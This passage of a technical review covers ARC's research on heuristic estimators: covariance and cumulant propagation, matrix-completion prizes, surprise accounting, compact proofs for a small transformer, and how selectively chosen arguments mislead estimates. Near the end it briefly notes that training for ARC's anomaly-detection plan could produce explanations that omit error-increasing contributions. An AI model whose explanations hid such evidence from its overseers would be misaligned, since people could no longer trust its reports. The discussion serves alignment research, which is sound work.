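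If the estimator calculates the listed covariances exactly, they are always consistent with each other, because they are all entries of the true covariance matrix. But cumulant propagation also approximates covariances after product gates, and several wrong approximations may together be incompatible with any distribution.

### Higher orders

For covariances, tracking every pair always avoids negative estimates of squares, and some readers may find the extra running time acceptable. At higher orders, Christiano and colleagues know of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown.

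Their example needs only one variable. X has mean 0, variance 1, κ₃ = 0, κ₄ = 100 and κ₅ = 0, where κₙ is the cumulant of n copies of X. The list leaves out κ₆, so the estimator uses zero. From the definition of cumulants,

- E[X⁴] = κ₄ + 3 = 103
- E[X⁶] = κ₆ + 15κ₄ + 15 = 0 + 1,500 + 15 = 1,515

and therefore

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000E[X²] − 200E[X⁴] + E[X⁶] = 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085.

The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 for E[X⁴] instead of 103. This error doesn't affect the conclusion. Repeating the calculation with 103X − X³ gives −9,094, so κ₆ must be at least 9,094.

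Maximum entropy doesn't help this time, because no distribution with these cumulants has the highest entropy. We can start with a Gaussian of variance just under 1 and, once in a million draws, replace the value with one near 100 or −100, with equal probability. These values add only 0.01 to the variance, but they add 100 to E[X⁴] and a million to E[X⁶]. If we instead use values near ±1,000 once in ten billion draws, they add 0.0001 to the variance, still 100 to E[X⁴], and 100 million to E[X⁶]. As the replacement values become rarer and larger, the entropy approaches that of an ordinary Gaussian without ever reaching it, while κ₆ grows without limit, and an infinite κ₆ would be useless as a default.

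In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution exists but is too hard to compute. If we know the joint distribution of every five of six variables, but not the cumulant of all six, then maximum entropy gives a definite value for the average of the product of all six. But Christiano and colleagues don't know how to approximate that value in polynomial time.

The average square of a long product is hard to estimate even if every covariance is known. For Gaussian variables with mean 0, the average of (X₁X₂⋯Xₙ)² is a sum of n! terms, one for each rearrangement of the variables. Adding only some of them can again give a negative number, and Christiano and colleagues know of no good general way to estimate the rest.

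### Sparse linear circuits

The simplest unsolved case is linear. An n × n matrix A maps n independent Gaussian inputs z to y = Az, and another matrix B maps y to the outputs x = By. The task is to estimate the variance of every output. Each variance is a sum of n³ terms. Fast matrix multiplication can calculate all the variances exactly, but with known methods its running time grows faster than n², which is roughly the time needed to read the two matrices.

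Sparse covariance propagation keeps to about n² steps by calculating only about n of the covariances between the y's and using zero for the others. This sometimes works very well. If each row of A is a slightly rotated copy of the row above, the covariances shrink exponentially with distance, and the pairs near the diagonal account for almost all of the total. But if a row of B has alternating signs, as in the chain, the estimated variance can be negative. The estimator has then added up about n² of the n³ terms and reached a negative total, although the full sum is a variance and can't be negative. When the listed pairs form a chain or a tree, maximum entropy gives a good guess for the remaining terms. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether this could be generalised. They wrote that if nothing better than 0 were possible, it would call into question some of their optimism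 about heuristic estimates.

ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for solving either of two problems drawn from this case. Both concern positive semidefinite matrices, under which no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance. The first problem is to find a fast test of whether a partly filled matrix, with its diagonal known, can be completed to a positive semidefinite one. In the second, A and some of the covariances between the y's are given, and the task is to find any positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with them. With m known entries, the running time had to be about n × m. A solution to the second problem would rule out negative variances, but the matrix it found need not be a good guess. In the three-variable example, 0.62 would be as acceptable as 0.81.

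Nobody sent in a complete solution. In *Matrix completion prize results*, ARC announced three partial prizes of $500 and concluded that it had probably not missed a simple solution. ARC was willing to accept small errors of size ε, but it wanted the running time to depend only on the number of digits of precision. In *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, Angell (2024) solved both problems with a running time that is polynomial in the precision, the weaker result that ARC had guessed was possible. With this dependence, each further digit multiplies the running time instead of adding to it.

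### What an efficient estimator can guarantee

A theorem in Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), shows that linearity and respect for proofs are compatible. The thesis considers circuits that take n bits and output 0 or 1, and the goal is to estimate the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates with one input bit fixed at 0 and at 1. Neyman's algorithm collects all the inequalities that its arguments prove, adds those that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different bits fixed, and finds a set of numbers that satisfies them all. It then fits a simple linear model to these numbers and uses the model to estimate the circuit. The algorithm runs in polynomial time.

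Given well-chosen arguments, the algorithm can reproduce an estimate that Neyman tested on 10,000 random logical formulas, each with ten variables and five clauses. The estimate accounted for 78% of the variation in the true values. But many sets of numbers usually satisfy the same inequalities, and the algorithm picks one more or less arbitrarily. With no arguments, it returns 0 for every circuit.

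Choosing the centre of the permitted region would be less arbitrary, but it would make the estimates depend on irrelevant facts. Three circuits about which nothing is known would each get an estimate of 1/2. If someone then mentioned a fourth circuit that outputs 1 when all three do, along with inequalities that hold for any such circuit, the original three estimates would each rise to 14/25.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further requirement to narrow the choice, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its current estimate of a sum is 90, then its estimate of what that estimate will be after it sees one more argument should also be 90.

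Neyman also proved that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator can be linear, respect proofs, and always give estimates between 0 and 1. If P = PP, then P = NP, and it would be possible to count the solutions of logical formulas in polynomial time.

The proof uses formulas with k clauses, each of which fails for one of the eight settings of its three variables. Neyman builds one large circuit whose extra inputs select the formula, so that it covers every choice of the failing settings. Its average output is (7/8)ᵏ. The estimator receives a proof of this average, together with proofs that the output is 0 whenever a given clause fails. Consider its estimates for single inputs:

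1. Where a clause fails, the estimates have to average 0. None can be negative, so each is exactly 0.
2. The remaining inputs make up a fraction (7/8)ᵏ of the total. Their estimates cannot exceed 1, but they have to bring the overall average up to (7/8)ᵏ, so each is exactly 1.

By linearity, the estimator now gives the exact average for every individual formula, and so counts its solutions.

ARC lowered its aims after this result and the matrix prize. In early 2023 it had hoped to find an estimator that would never give a weighted sum of the variables a negative variance. It now asks only that the estimated variance of a weighted sum be non-negative once someone has supplied a proof for those weights, and it expects the guesses at missing covariances to change with each new proof. In the three-variable example, the proof for X − 2Y + Z requires Cov(X, Z) to be at least 0.6. An estimator that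 used 0.6 would still give X − 1.8Y + Z a variance of −0.04 until someone supplied the proof for those weights.

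## A Boolean circuit: weighing the cost of an explanation against its accuracy

For the first arithmetic circuit, a list of three pairs gives the same correct estimate as a list of all 21. Most people would call the shorter list the better explanation, but a program that searches for lists needs a numerical score to compare them. The score must also handle harder cases, where a longer list gives a slightly better estimate.

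Christiano and colleagues made a tentative proposal in 2022. Let φ be the fact that needs explaining, Ẽ(φ, π) the probability that the estimator gives it when supplied with the argument π, and |π| the length of the argument. The quality of the explanation is then

log₂ Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|.

They were thinking of a particular kind of bad explanation. Suppose a circuit takes n inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and always outputs TRUE. Anyone can prove this by trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Christiano and colleagues accept the proof as an explanation, but a poor one, because each of the 2ⁿ checks seems to succeed by coincidence. If n is 8, there are 256 combinations. Fair coins would all land the right way with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so an empty argument scores −256. The exhaustive proof raises the probability to 1, whose logarithm is 0, but it has 256 steps and so scores −256 as well. (The paper gives the starting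 probability as 2⁻ⁿ, which looks like a slip.)

They don't think the formula is right as it stands, since some steps in an argument are routine and shouldn't count as surprising. But they find it plausible that, for some score of this kind, every true statement has an explanation whose score, |π| − log₂ Ẽ(φ, π), is not much more than the length of the statement in bits. There are at most 2ᵏ statements of k bits, so a well-calibrated estimator should give a probability below 2⁻ᵏ to at most about one true statement of that length. A circuit with 1,000 gates and 100 inputs takes roughly 20,000 bits to write down. If it always outputs TRUE, there should be an explanation with a score of about 20,000, whereas checking every input takes about 10³⁰ steps.

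### Surprise accounting

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center developed this idea into what it calls surprise accounting. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so ten heads in a row come to 10 bits. The score of an explanation, where lower is better, is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts how often the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the fact still looks given the explanation.

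ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs. Two trees, each with seven AND and OR gates, reduce the same eight inputs to one value each, and a final OR gate combines the two results. Some values pass through a NOT gate before the next gate. The wiring looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise given the explanation (bits) | Total (bits) |
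|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus a pattern in the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus a pattern in the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second row takes 1 bit to state because the final gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each of the 256 outputs now carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1. This observation proves nothing, but it removes more than half of the total surprise.

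The third row comes from comparing each value entering a gate in one tree with the value at the same place in the other. At the eight inputs, exactly one of the two values passes through a NOT gate. At the seven later places, which include the pair of values entering the final OR, either both values pass through a NOT gate or neither does. These 15 observations take 1 bit each, in addition to the 1 bit for the OR gate.

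These 15 pairs are correlations like those in the earlier circuits, and the estimator carries them forward in the same way. The two values in each input pair are opposites, so their correlation is −1. Two corresponding gates in the first layer can both output TRUE only if both are ORs, and even then only half the time. Averaged over the four possible combinations of gates, the probability that both output TRUE is 1/8. It would be 1/4 if they were independent, so their correlation is −0.5. Each further layer halves the correlation, to −0.25 and then −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The explanation therefore takes 15 bits and reduces the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, a net gain of only 0.08 bits.

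The last row adds the missing relation. Wherever one tree has an AND gate, the other has an OR. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) equals (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the second tree computes the opposite of the first. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output. The seven pairs of gates use 7 bits, and no surprise about the output remains.

### Cheaper explanations of the same circuit

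ARC argues that 23 bits is probably the minimum because of how it built the circuit. It chose one tree at random, copied and negated it, and joined the two with an OR gate. ARC added no other structure, so there should be none to find, unless the construction was "accidentally redundant".

It was redundant, at least as a way of getting a circuit that always outputs TRUE. The expression (x OR y) OR (NOT x OR NOT y) is always TRUE, although its two halves are not opposites. For a cheaper explanation, first use De Morgan's laws to move every NOT gate back to the inputs, switching ANDs and ORs where necessary. This is possible for any circuit of this shape, so it costs no surprise. The rewritten circuit always outputs TRUE if three conditions hold:

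- The final gate is an OR, which costs 1 bit.
- Each input enters one tree as it is and the other negated, which costs 8 bits.
- No two corresponding gates are both ANDs. Three in four random pairs satisfy this, so each costs 0.415 bits and the seven together cost 2.9.

The total is 11.9 bits, about half of ARC's figure.

Even these conditions are stricter than necessary. Let p be the chance that two corresponding subtrees are never both FALSE. If both trees have an OR gate on top, only one of their two pairs of subtrees needs this property for the trees to have it too. If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, both pairs need it, and if both gates are ANDs, even that is not enough. The chance one level up is therefore (2p + p²)/4. It starts at 1/2 for a single input and falls to 0.098 after three levels. The final gate must be an OR, which halves the chance to 0.049, so about one circuit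 in 20 of this shape always outputs TRUE. An explanation that applied these rules would take only 4.3 bits.

So the 23 bits measure how rare the mirror-image pattern is, and that pattern is much rarer than a constant output. The mirror image also explains why exactly one of the trees is TRUE on every input. If the constant output is the only fact to be explained, the weaker and less memorable explanation scores better under surprise accounting.

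### When to stop looking

ARC's general test compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the fact. If training had to pick a network out of 2⁴⁰ equally likely candidates to get some behaviour, a 40-bit explanation leaves nothing more to explain. For a network that has memorised facts, ARC accepts a lookup table if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks released in January 2026, includes one complete example. A network with ten weights receives two numbers and has to report the position of the smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ change between six regions of the plane. The accounting is as follows:

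- The signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1, cost 14 bits.
- In four of the regions it only matters which coefficient is larger, at 1 bit each.
- In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal. They agree to one part in 2¹¹, which costs 11 bits for each region.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers this "plausibly" equal to the optimisation that training applied and says it more or less fully understands the network. The match is a judgement, because nobody has counted the bits of optimisation separately.

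Checking region by region is another form of the exhaustive proof, and it doesn't extend to deeper networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the bits of surprise soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is the most that training could have selected. ARC has a fairly good account of a network with 32 weights, but not of one with 432. It now puts less effort into full understanding than into an easier standard, which compares the error of an estimate with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation.

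### Proofs and estimates for a small transformer

Formal proofs involve a similar trade-off. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project which ARC funded. Each network receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It takes a weighted average over its inputs, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, and then copies the number with the most weight.

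Gross and colleagues wrote 102 procedures for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The table shows four of them, with figures averaged over all the networks. The last column gives the number of free parameters that would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions held.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Parameters left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
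| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Avoid checking combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one trick for bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The second proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right whenever the input contains only the largest number, the last number and one other, then it is also right on mixtures of these cases. This proof needs about four million times less computation, and the bound falls by less than five percentage points. The third proof reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points.

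The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they must allow for the worst case in whatever they leave out. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices and has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the table with that pattern causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the worst way the small errors could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

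ARC considers this the main argument against relying on proofs for large networks. A heuristic estimator can presume that the small errors are unrelated. ARC sees the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound as counterparts of the two terms in surprise accounting. Surprise accounting has the advantage that both its terms are in bits, while proof length is measured in arithmetic operations and tightness in percentage points, which have no common unit.

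*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) builds such an estimator for a network with the same design but ten inputs, all different. There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible input sequences, and the estimator takes about three seconds. For each quantity inside the network, it stores ten averages, one for the lowest tenth of the quantity's values, one for the next tenth, and so on. To combine two quantities, it assumes they are independent, computes all 100 combinations, sorts them and averages them in groups of ten. With one group instead of ten, the method reduces to mean propagation.

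The estimator treats each possible correct answer separately:

1. It computes the distribution of the attention scores for the largest number and for the others. This step is exact apart from the grouping into tenths.
2. It turns the scores into weights by dividing each number's share by the total. Here it presumes for the first time that the shares are independent.
3. It adds up the contributions to each possible output, treating them as independent too.
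4. It estimates the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and takes the average.

For the trained network, the estimate of this average was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. The agreement looks less impressive when measured by the shortfall from 1, which was estimated as 0.00008 but was actually 0.00010. Wu also made 100 less accurate networks by adding random noise to every weight. For these networks, the estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten groups consistently lowered the estimate.

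Only a rough comparison with the proofs is possible. Gross and colleagues report results mostly for networks with four inputs, and they count correct answers, whereas Wu averages the probability of the correct answer.

Nobody has worked out the total surprise of Wu's estimate. Wu takes the budget to be roughly the number of parameters in the network, about 8,500, or less if the behaviour doesn't depend on their exact values. He strongly suspects that the total surprise exceeds this budget. If it does, the estimate, though accurate, would not count as a full explanation.

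### What a list of covariances costs

In 2024 ARC planned to give an explanation adjustable parameters and tune them to minimize the total surprise. When the explanation is a list of covariances, this requires a rule for calculating the surprise of the list itself, and there are at least three candidates.

**Description length** is the number of bits needed to write down the list. A set of 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs, so naming one pair takes log₂ 499,500, or about 19 bits, regardless of how strong the correlation is. A simpler variant could count each pair on the list as 1 bit.

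**Information gain** measures how far the list moves the estimator from its default of independence. To calculate it, we divide each sample's probability under the model with the listed correlations by its probability under the model without them, then average the logarithm of this ratio over samples. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the result is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits per sample, which is 1.2 bits for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.007 bits for a correlation of 0.1.

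**Computation** is the number of steps the estimator performs. Each listed pair adds about the same number of steps, whether its correlation is strong or weak.

In the Boolean circuit, description length and information gain agree. By default, each of the four combinations of values for two corresponding gates has probability 1/4. Saying that the gates differ leaves two combinations with probability 1/2 each, so the information gain is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Recording "same" or "different" also takes 1 bit. The two measures agree only because there is one circuit and each relation counts once, whereas a correlation between variables inside a network recurs in every sample.

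With 1,000 variables, the three rules can rank two lists differently.

| List | Description length | Information gain per sample | Covariances to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair with correlation 0.9 | 19 bits | 1.2 bits | 1 |
| 100 separate pairs with correlation 0.1 | about 1,370 bits | 0.7 bits | 100 |

Description length and computation favour the single pair. Information gain favours the hundred weak ones.

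The disagreement is worse in the first arithmetic circuit, whose list includes the pair (t, z₂), where t = 1 + z₂. The correlation is exactly 1, so the information gain is infinite. Yet the pair is as easy to name as any other, and the estimator needs only one addition to compute its covariance. Such exact relations are common in circuits and are often the most useful to point out. A rule based on information gain would have to cap the penalty it assigns to them.

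It is also unclear whether information gain should count against an explanation at all. In data compression, a model that captures a correlation of 0.9 saves 1.2 bits for every sample it encodes. Naming the pair takes 19 bits, and the total saving exceeds that after 16 samples. The information-gain rule instead counts the same 1.2 bits against the list.

### Problems with adding up the bits

Surprise accounting needs a probability for the fact, but the estimators in the earlier sections return a single number. In the Boolean circuit, an estimate of 0.78 can serve as the probability of TRUE. If the output is a real number, someone has to decide how large an error to expect. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, an error of 0.01 adds 0.7 bits of surprise compared with a perfect estimate. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the same error adds 72 bits. When cumulant propagation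 returns a negative probability, the surprise is undefined.

Even with a probability, it is unclear how to add bits we count once to bits that recur with every input. ARC's circuit has 256 possible inputs, and ARC counts all of them. If we counted only half, the pattern of NOT gates would still add 15 bits but would save only 7.5, making it worse than no pattern. For a network whose inputs are real numbers, there is no natural number of inputs to count. As we count more, any lasting improvement in accuracy eventually outweighs any fixed number of bits, so the length of the best list depends on how many inputs we count.

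ARC notes that its total closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for statistical models. That score includes a penalty for each fitted parameter equal to half the logarithm of the number of data points, or about 10 bits per parameter for a million points. But the penalty applies to parameters fitted to data, and a list of covariances contains none.

Finally, the estimator's designer can shorten the argument by moving some of its content into the estimator's defaults. An argument that lists all 499,500 pairs is very long, but it takes only 1 bit if the estimator has a built-in switch between tracking means only and tracking every covariance. A switch that replaces the calculation with a sampled average would also take 1 bit, and it would appear to explain almost anything. Wu found it confusing to separate the transformer's estimator from the argument, and treated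 the two as one object.

The figure of 23 bits for the Boolean circuit depends on a default assumption of this kind, that every gate is an AND or an OR with equal probability. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, learning that the final gate is an OR would take 4 bits instead of 1. There is no agreed rule for choosing which set of circuits to compare with.

Counting computation reveals some of this hidden work. Tracking every covariance takes the same amount of computation whether a long list or a switch specifies it, and sampling requires a separate run for each input. But an estimator that stores the right answer can return it in one step, so computation alone cannot be the measure either.

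## A long sum: how selectively chosen terms mislead the estimate

An estimate based on a list of correlations can be far off even when every entry is correct, because someone chose which entries to include. A true fact about one part of a sum can move the estimate of the whole sum away from the true value. A proved bound avoids this problem because it narrows the range of possible values no matter who proved it or why.

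Christiano and colleagues give an example with three terms, A, B and C, each of which is +1 or −1. With no other information, the estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2.

Listing terms selectively can cause a much larger error in a longer sum. Take 10,000 values of ±1 with no visible pattern. Their sum has a standard deviation of √10,000, so it is typically about 100 away from zero. Suppose 4,950 of the values are +1 and 5,050 are −1, so the sum is −100. If no values are listed, the estimator returns 0, which is off by 100. If someone lists only the positive values, the estimator uses 0 for all the others and returns 4,950, which is off by 5,050.

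Terms chosen at random would not mislead the estimate in this way. They would improve it on average, although about half of them would make it worse, and the typical error after 5,000 terms would be about 71. The deductive estimator treats random and selected lists the same way. An inductive reasoner who mistook the 4,950 positive values for a random sample would do even worse, guessing 10,000.

### The variance of a sum

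The same thing happens with covariances. Suppose 100 variables each have variance 1, and each of the 4,950 pairs has a covariance of 0.03 or −0.03, with no pattern in the signs. The variance of their sum is 100 plus twice the total of the covariances. The positive and negative covariances nearly cancel, so the true variance is usually within a few units of 100.

A list that contains the variances and only the positive covariances, about 2,475 of them, gives

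100 + 2 × 2,475 × 0.03 = 248.5.

A list with only the negative covariances gives an estimate of −48.5, which is clearly wrong because a variance cannot be negative. The error in the estimate of 248.5 is harder to detect. In nearly every case of this kind, some set of Gaussian variables has exactly the listed covariances and zeros everywhere else, so no consistency check would catch the error. The maximum-entropy default, which corrected the estimate for the chain of variables, makes this one worse. It assigns a positive correlation to two variables that share positively correlated neighbours, which raises the estimate to roughly 330.

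### More arguments, opposing arguments and proved bounds

In a finite sum, the error disappears once the estimator has seen enough arguments, but only very late. An honest list would have to cover about 98% of the 10,000 values before an opponent could no longer shift the estimate by 100.

In an infinite sum the error need never disappear. Christiano and colleagues consider series such as

±1 ± 1/2^(2/3) ± 1/3^(2/3) ± 1/4^(2/3) ± …

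with random signs. The variance of the total is about 3.6, so the series almost certainly converges, usually to a value within a few units of zero. But it doesn't converge absolutely, which means that the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative terms alone. Listing the positive terms among the first 307,000 or so brings the estimate to about 100. Adding the negative terms among the first 2.4 million takes it down to about −100, and further positive terms can bring it back up. This can go on forever.

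Another idea is to let two people with opposite aims take turns revealing terms. Suppose each of 10,000 terms is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average term is 0, and the sum is typically about 141 away from zero. The person who wants a high estimate reveals a 2 at each turn, and the person who wants a low one reveals a −1. Each round adds 1 to the estimate, which reaches about 3,333 by the time the 2s run out. Both people reveal true values and take the same number of turns, but the estimate rises because the 2s are larger in size than the −1s. When Christiano and colleagues apply these values to the infinite series, the estimate goes to infinity although the true sum is finite.

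Proved bounds limit the size of the error, but they don't make the estimate settle. Suppose we replace the total of the ±1 series by −1 if it is below −1 and by 1 if it is above 1. (The paper defines this through the partial sums, so the bounds hold even if nobody can prove that the series converges.) If the listed terms add up to −100, the remaining terms would have to contribute more than 99 to bring the total above −1. With a variance of 3.6, that is extremely unlikely, so the estimate is close to −1. Another selection of terms brings it close to 1, and the estimate can switch between the two forever, with very little estimated uncertainty each time.

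Knowing how the person chose the terms would help. Suppose someone who wants the highest possible estimate could have revealed any of the 10,000 values, but stops after 4,950 positive ones. The other 5,050 are then presumably −1, which gives the correct sum of −100. Christiano and colleagues point out that a heuristic estimator cannot reason this way, since it makes no assumptions about where its arguments came from.

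They think that estimates fail to converge only for "poorly behaved" quantities, though they have no definition that separates these from the rest. They want an estimator that, given a good argument about twin primes, for example, will keep roughly the same estimate however many misleading arguments an opponent adds. This would be impossible if selective arguments could prevent convergence for every quantity.

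### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues studied the related question of how an estimator should combine arguments that were not chosen to mislead it. Their principle of unpredictable errors is based on the idea that an estimator should already have corrected any error it could predict.

The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, the estimate is 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the sum. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, and learning this raises the estimate for the sum to 90.5. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate is 78, the true value.

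The simplest formal version of the principle is called iterated estimation. For any quantity Y, any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

On the left, the estimator has only the arguments in Π′ and estimates what its answer would be if it had all of Π. This estimate should equal its current answer. The requirement is modeled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, by which the average of one's future expectation equals one's current expectation.

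A second property, error orthogonality, concerns the estimates of other quantities. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both subsets of Π, then for any quantities X and Y,

Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. If this error were correlated with the estimate of X under the estimator's model, the estimator could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X.

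Neither property prevents selective arguments from misleading the estimate. Nine of the 20 digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. Listing only those nine gives an estimate of 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, which is further from 78 than the original 90. Iterated estimation still holds for this list, because before the nine digits are given, the estimate of the later estimate is 90. But iterated estimation applies to a fixed set of arguments, and someone chose this set after looking at the digits.

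An estimator could satisfy both properties without estimating anything better, by detecting questions about its own output and returning the required answer. The properties also give little guidance to someone still writing the estimator, because even the simplest equation contains the estimator's own code.

### Why accuracy failed as a substitute

The 2024 paper therefore tries replacing the outer estimate with a real average over many problems. Let Y vary over some distribution of problems, let f be an estimator, and let X be any other number that one can compute from the problem. Then f is "X-accurate" if

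E[(Y − f)X] = 0.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator f = 3c₂ has the same average as Y, and its error, 2c₁, is uncorrelated with f. But f is not c₁-accurate, because the average of its error times c₁ is 2 rather than 0. Adding 2c₁ makes the estimate perfect. In general, f is X-accurate when adding a multiple of X cannot reduce its mean squared error. Linear regression produces estimators of this kind, so it seems a natural way to merge several estimates into one.

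Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on the expected product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0. This equals a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is a product of covariances. For four variables,

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃).

With 20 variables, the sum has about 655 million terms. An argument here is a formula that adds up some of them. A short formula can cover a huge number of terms. For example, if 100 variables are split into groups of four, multiplying 25 brackets, each a sum of three products, covers 3²⁵ terms, or about 847 billion.

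Merging two such partial sums accurately by regression requires knowing how many terms they share. If they are equally long, the best merge gives each a weight of 1/(1 + r), where r is the fraction of terms that they share, so it adds sums with no terms in common and averages identical ones. The overlap is easy to count by comparing two lists of pairs entry by entry, but hard to count when each sum is a short formula that stands for billions of terms. The paper proves that counting the overlap is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and it conjectures that no other efficient and exactly accurate merge exists. Sampling can approximate the overlap, but the paper's method can take exponentially long if two very large partial sums differ by only one term.

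The other test was the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Presuming independence in different ways gives three quick estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all the entries. For the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), these estimates are 9, 9 and 10.125, while the permanent is 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8.

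Regression can merge the three estimates accurately over random Gaussian matrices, but the result is sometimes negative for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. A more natural merge for such matrices multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-matrix estimate. In the example, this gives 9 × 9 / 10.125 = 8, the exact answer. But this merge isn't accurate in the paper's sense, because it multiplies corrections instead of adding them. The accuracy requirement is hard to defend if it favours the regression over this formula.

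The researchers' most general objection to accuracy is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of which problems to average over. They rejected accuracy and were left without a formal version of the principle that satisfied them, so they turned to modelling the distribution of a network's internal activations. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. This goal doesn't require an estimator to estimate itself, but it leaves open how to merge arguments in general.

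### Guarding against a selective list

One way to address selective arguments is to count the bits needed to specify each term, as surprise accounting does. In the sum of 10,000 values, each listed value takes 1 bit, because it was equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose we know that the sum is −100 and want to explain it.

| Values listed | Estimate | Cost of the list (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
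|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 100 negative values | −100 | 100 | 7.0 | 107 |
| 100 positive values | 100 | 100 | 9.9 | 109.9 |
| All 4,950 positive values | 4,950 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 10,000 |

The empty list scores best by a wide margin, as it should, since a sum of −100 needs no special explanation. The charge even rules out the second list, which gives exactly the right estimate only because someone chose the terms to fit. But the calculation uses the true sum. When that is unknown, as with the probability of a very rare failure, only the charge for the list is left, and it is the same for 100 selected terms as for 100 random ones. Christiano and colleagues accept that a selective list would still mislead an estimator under surprise accounting, but they expect the charge to help in the search for better lists.

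Another reply is to use a neutral procedure to choose the list. Choosing at random removes the bias but is slow, since 1,000 random terms reduce the typical error only from 100 to 95. A rule that selects important terms is quicker but can be biased even if nobody intends it. If the terms are 2s and −1s, as in the debate, listing the largest first means listing all the 2s, and the estimate rises to about 6,667. A rule that keeps only large covariances would be biased in the same way if a few large positive ones balanced many small negative ones.

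For problems with purely random parameters, there may be no list to choose. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats such cases, including untrained networks, as having no structure for an explanation to describe. But for worst-case problems, the estimator receives an optimised "advice string". The version of this goal in *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* includes a separate algorithm to measure the quality of an explanation.

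The remaining reply is to trust only a list that training produces alongside the model. This would stop anyone from choosing terms afterwards to support a conclusion, but training would then select the terms, and its objective can also favour a misleading selection. For instance, ARC's plan for detecting abnormal behaviour calls for arguments that make the estimate of a network's average error low. If training rewarded only a low estimate, it could produce a list that includes the contributions that reduce the error and omits those that increase it. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a plan to use a loss function for the quality of explanations to determine how much each feature matters. That function would have to penalise omissions from the list.

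## Wide random networks: tracking every cumulant up to a fixed order

For a network with random weights, an estimator can track every cumulant up to some order K and ignore the rest. Wu and colleagues took this approach in May 2026. On wide networks with few layers, their method was as accurate as random sampling but used far less computation and never ran the network on an input.

### The task

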